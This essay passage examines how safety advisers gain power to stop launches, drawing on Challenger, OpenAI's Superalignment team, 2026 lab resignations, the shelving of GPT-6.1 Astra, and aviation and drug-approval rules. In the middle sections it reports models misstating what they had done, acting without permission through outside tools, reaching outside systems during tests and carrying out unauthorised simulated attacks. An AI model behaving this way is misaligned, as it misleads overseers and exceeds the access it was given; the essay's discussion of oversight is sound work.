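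Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, argued their case again and stopped when they saw they were persuading no one. A senior executive, Jerald Mason, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund and three other managers then decided to recommend the launch. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior man at the launch site, would not sign the recommendation, so another vice-president signed it in Utah and faxed it over. The next day, Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people aboard.

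Boisjoly testified that the engineers had been expected to prove beyond doubt that the launch was unsafe, when contractors normally had to prove that it was safe. With evidence this thin, the side that had to prove its case was likely to lose. The engineers had mostly compared launches with O-ring damage, which made their evidence weaker than it could have been. When the commission included the launches without damage, it found that O-rings had been damaged on all four launches below 65°F but on only three of the twenty warmer ones.

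In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that the managers were following NASA's normal practice of requiring numbers to support any engineering position. She disputed the usual account, in which they knowingly gambled with lives. That may be a fair defence of the individuals, but requiring numbers still favours the launch if it will go ahead when engineers can't provide them.

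By Hardy's account, Thiokol could have vetoed the Challenger launch. But the veto belonged to managers rather than engineers, and those managers were responsible for keeping NASA's business. The commission concluded that they reversed Thiokol's initial recommendation against launching "to accommodate a major customer". The senior NASA officials who made the final decision never heard about that recommendation.

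### OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI created its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI much more capable than themselves. It promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had struggled to get computing power. *Fortune* then reported that the team had never received the promised share. OpenAI disbanded the team and moved its remaining members into other groups. Leike joined Anthropic.

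The departures led to some changes, mainly in what former staff could say, but OpenAI did not restore the team or its computing power. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left in April, had refused to promise not to criticise OpenAI, even though this put at risk shares worth most of his family's wealth. After *Vox* revealed in May that OpenAI asked departing staff for such promises, the company stopped enforcing them. It also set up its board's safety committee that month. In June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking AI companies to let staff raise concerns without retaliation.

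### Resignations and a call to leave in 2026

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after three years there and at OpenAI, and wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives". Coxon had worked on training new models, not on a safety team. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Coxon did not call the companies' safety work fake, but thought it inadequate to the pressure on it. The resignation made it easier for people who stayed to speak out. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and remained there, replied publicly that Coxon was right and that the company did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) notes that earlier resignations had not drawn this sort of support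 from key staff still at the company.

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October. Robinson called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI answered that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary.

On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, asked safety-minded staff to follow them. His *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026) argued that safety work inside the companies was not slowing the race enough, and sometimes conflicted with releasing the next model. He offered staff a place to go in his non-profit, LawZero, which had just received commitments of more than $200 million from Canada and Germany. That offer makes leaving more useful, as in the last row of the table, but it also means Bengio was recruiting.

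Bengio accepts that there are real reasons to stay, above all access to information and resources that the public lacks. Many safety researchers also fear that less conscientious people would replace them, according to Joe Benton's *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026). Benton left in late August to join METR, which independently assesses the risks of AI systems. Leaving this way lets a researcher keep a voice, provided the companies let METR see enough. Benton wants the companies to report dangerous incidents and submit to outside assessment, because at present a company could lose control of a system without the public knowing.

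### Who stopped GPT-6.1 Astra

The best recent argument for staying is OpenAI's decision on 28 September to heed its researchers' concerns and hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. According to Zeff's *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026), the model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more prone to continue tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe.

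Either OpenAI's leadership or the board's safety committee could have stopped the release, while the researchers could only advise. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, explained the decision publicly, but neither Jain nor the journalists who covered it said who had made it. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) described the decision as "seemingly unilateral", meaning that OpenAI apparently acted without a government order.

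OpenAI was under some commercial pressure to go ahead with the release. Its annual developer conference was the next day, and Jackson noted that some users responded to the news by promising to switch to Anthropic. But no public account describes an investor, customer or executive threatening OpenAI to force the release, and much of the pressure was against it. OpenAI had paused its largest planned training run in August, after an unreleased model reached outside systems during tests, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). It had paused training of its most advanced models again the week before the decision, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the day after, as Beaumont reported.

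So the researchers were advising leaders who already wanted to slow down. Sam Altman had told staff that month that OpenAI might coordinate a pause with its rivals. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, linked this shift partly to the resignations and former researchers' warnings. The resignations and warnings may have helped, but the August pause came three weeks before Coxon left, so the incidents probably mattered more.

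OpenAI also gave up fairly little by shelving the model. It planned to build later versions on the same base model, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. GPT-6 Astra was already on the market, although Britain's AI Security Institute had just found that it carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models. The decision shows that safety researchers without a veto can stop a release when their leaders are receptive, but it is little evidence of what would happen if the leaders wanted to launch.

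### Giving advice some force

One remedy is to require a signature. Under American aviation rules, an airline flight can't leave until both the captain and a dispatcher have signed a release, and they may sign only if both believe the flight is safe. Either can therefore stop the flight by not signing. Requiring Thiokol's signature didn't protect Challenger, because when one employee wouldn't sign, a more senior one could. The rule has to name a signer whom the people who want the launch can't replace at short notice.

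What happens by default if nobody decides also matters. When Frances Kelsey reviewed the sedative thalidomide for the US Food and Drug Administration in 1960, a new drug could go on sale after 60 days unless the agency objected. Kelsey was able to hold out without proving that thalidomide was dangerous, because each time she found the application incomplete and asked for more evidence, the 60 days started again. The manufacturer contacted the agency about 50 times to press for approval. In late 1961 doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects, and the company withdrew its application the following March. Congress then changed the law so that a new drug can't go on sale until the agency approves it.

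OpenAI has proposed something similar for training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published the same day it shelved the model, argues that companies should need structured safety documentation before they continue any major run of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. OpenAI calls full safety cases, like those used in aviation and nuclear power, an aspiration. If the managers who want the run can also approve the documents, the rule will add less protection than it seems to.

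Some industries let any worker stop a dangerous job, but that authority is weak by itself. Everyone on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig had it in April 2010, when a blowout killed 11 people. Federal investigators concluded that the crew's failure to stop work after repeated warnings contributed to the disaster. The well was weeks behind schedule, and anyone who stopped work would have had to justify an expensive delay.

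Protection from retaliation may make people more willing to use such powers. *Coal Mine Safety* (Morantz, 2013) found that unionised underground coal mines in the United States had 14 to 32 per cent fewer traumatic injuries and 29 to 83 per cent fewer deaths than non-unionised ones. Unions do many things besides protecting miners who object, so the study can't isolate the effect of that protection.

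California's AI law now protects staff who assess or manage the most severe risks if they report a serious danger to the authorities, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. A researcher who trains models, as Coxon did, might not be covered. The law also protects staff for reporting a danger, not for stopping a release, so a warning helps only if it reaches someone who can act in time.

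Larkfield could combine these rules by requiring a signature on each release from a safety engineer whose pay and job the product's managers don't control. An overcautious engineer could then block a good product, so the board would need the power to overrule the engineer. The directors could require that they do so only by a recorded vote, with the engineer present and the objection attached to the minutes.
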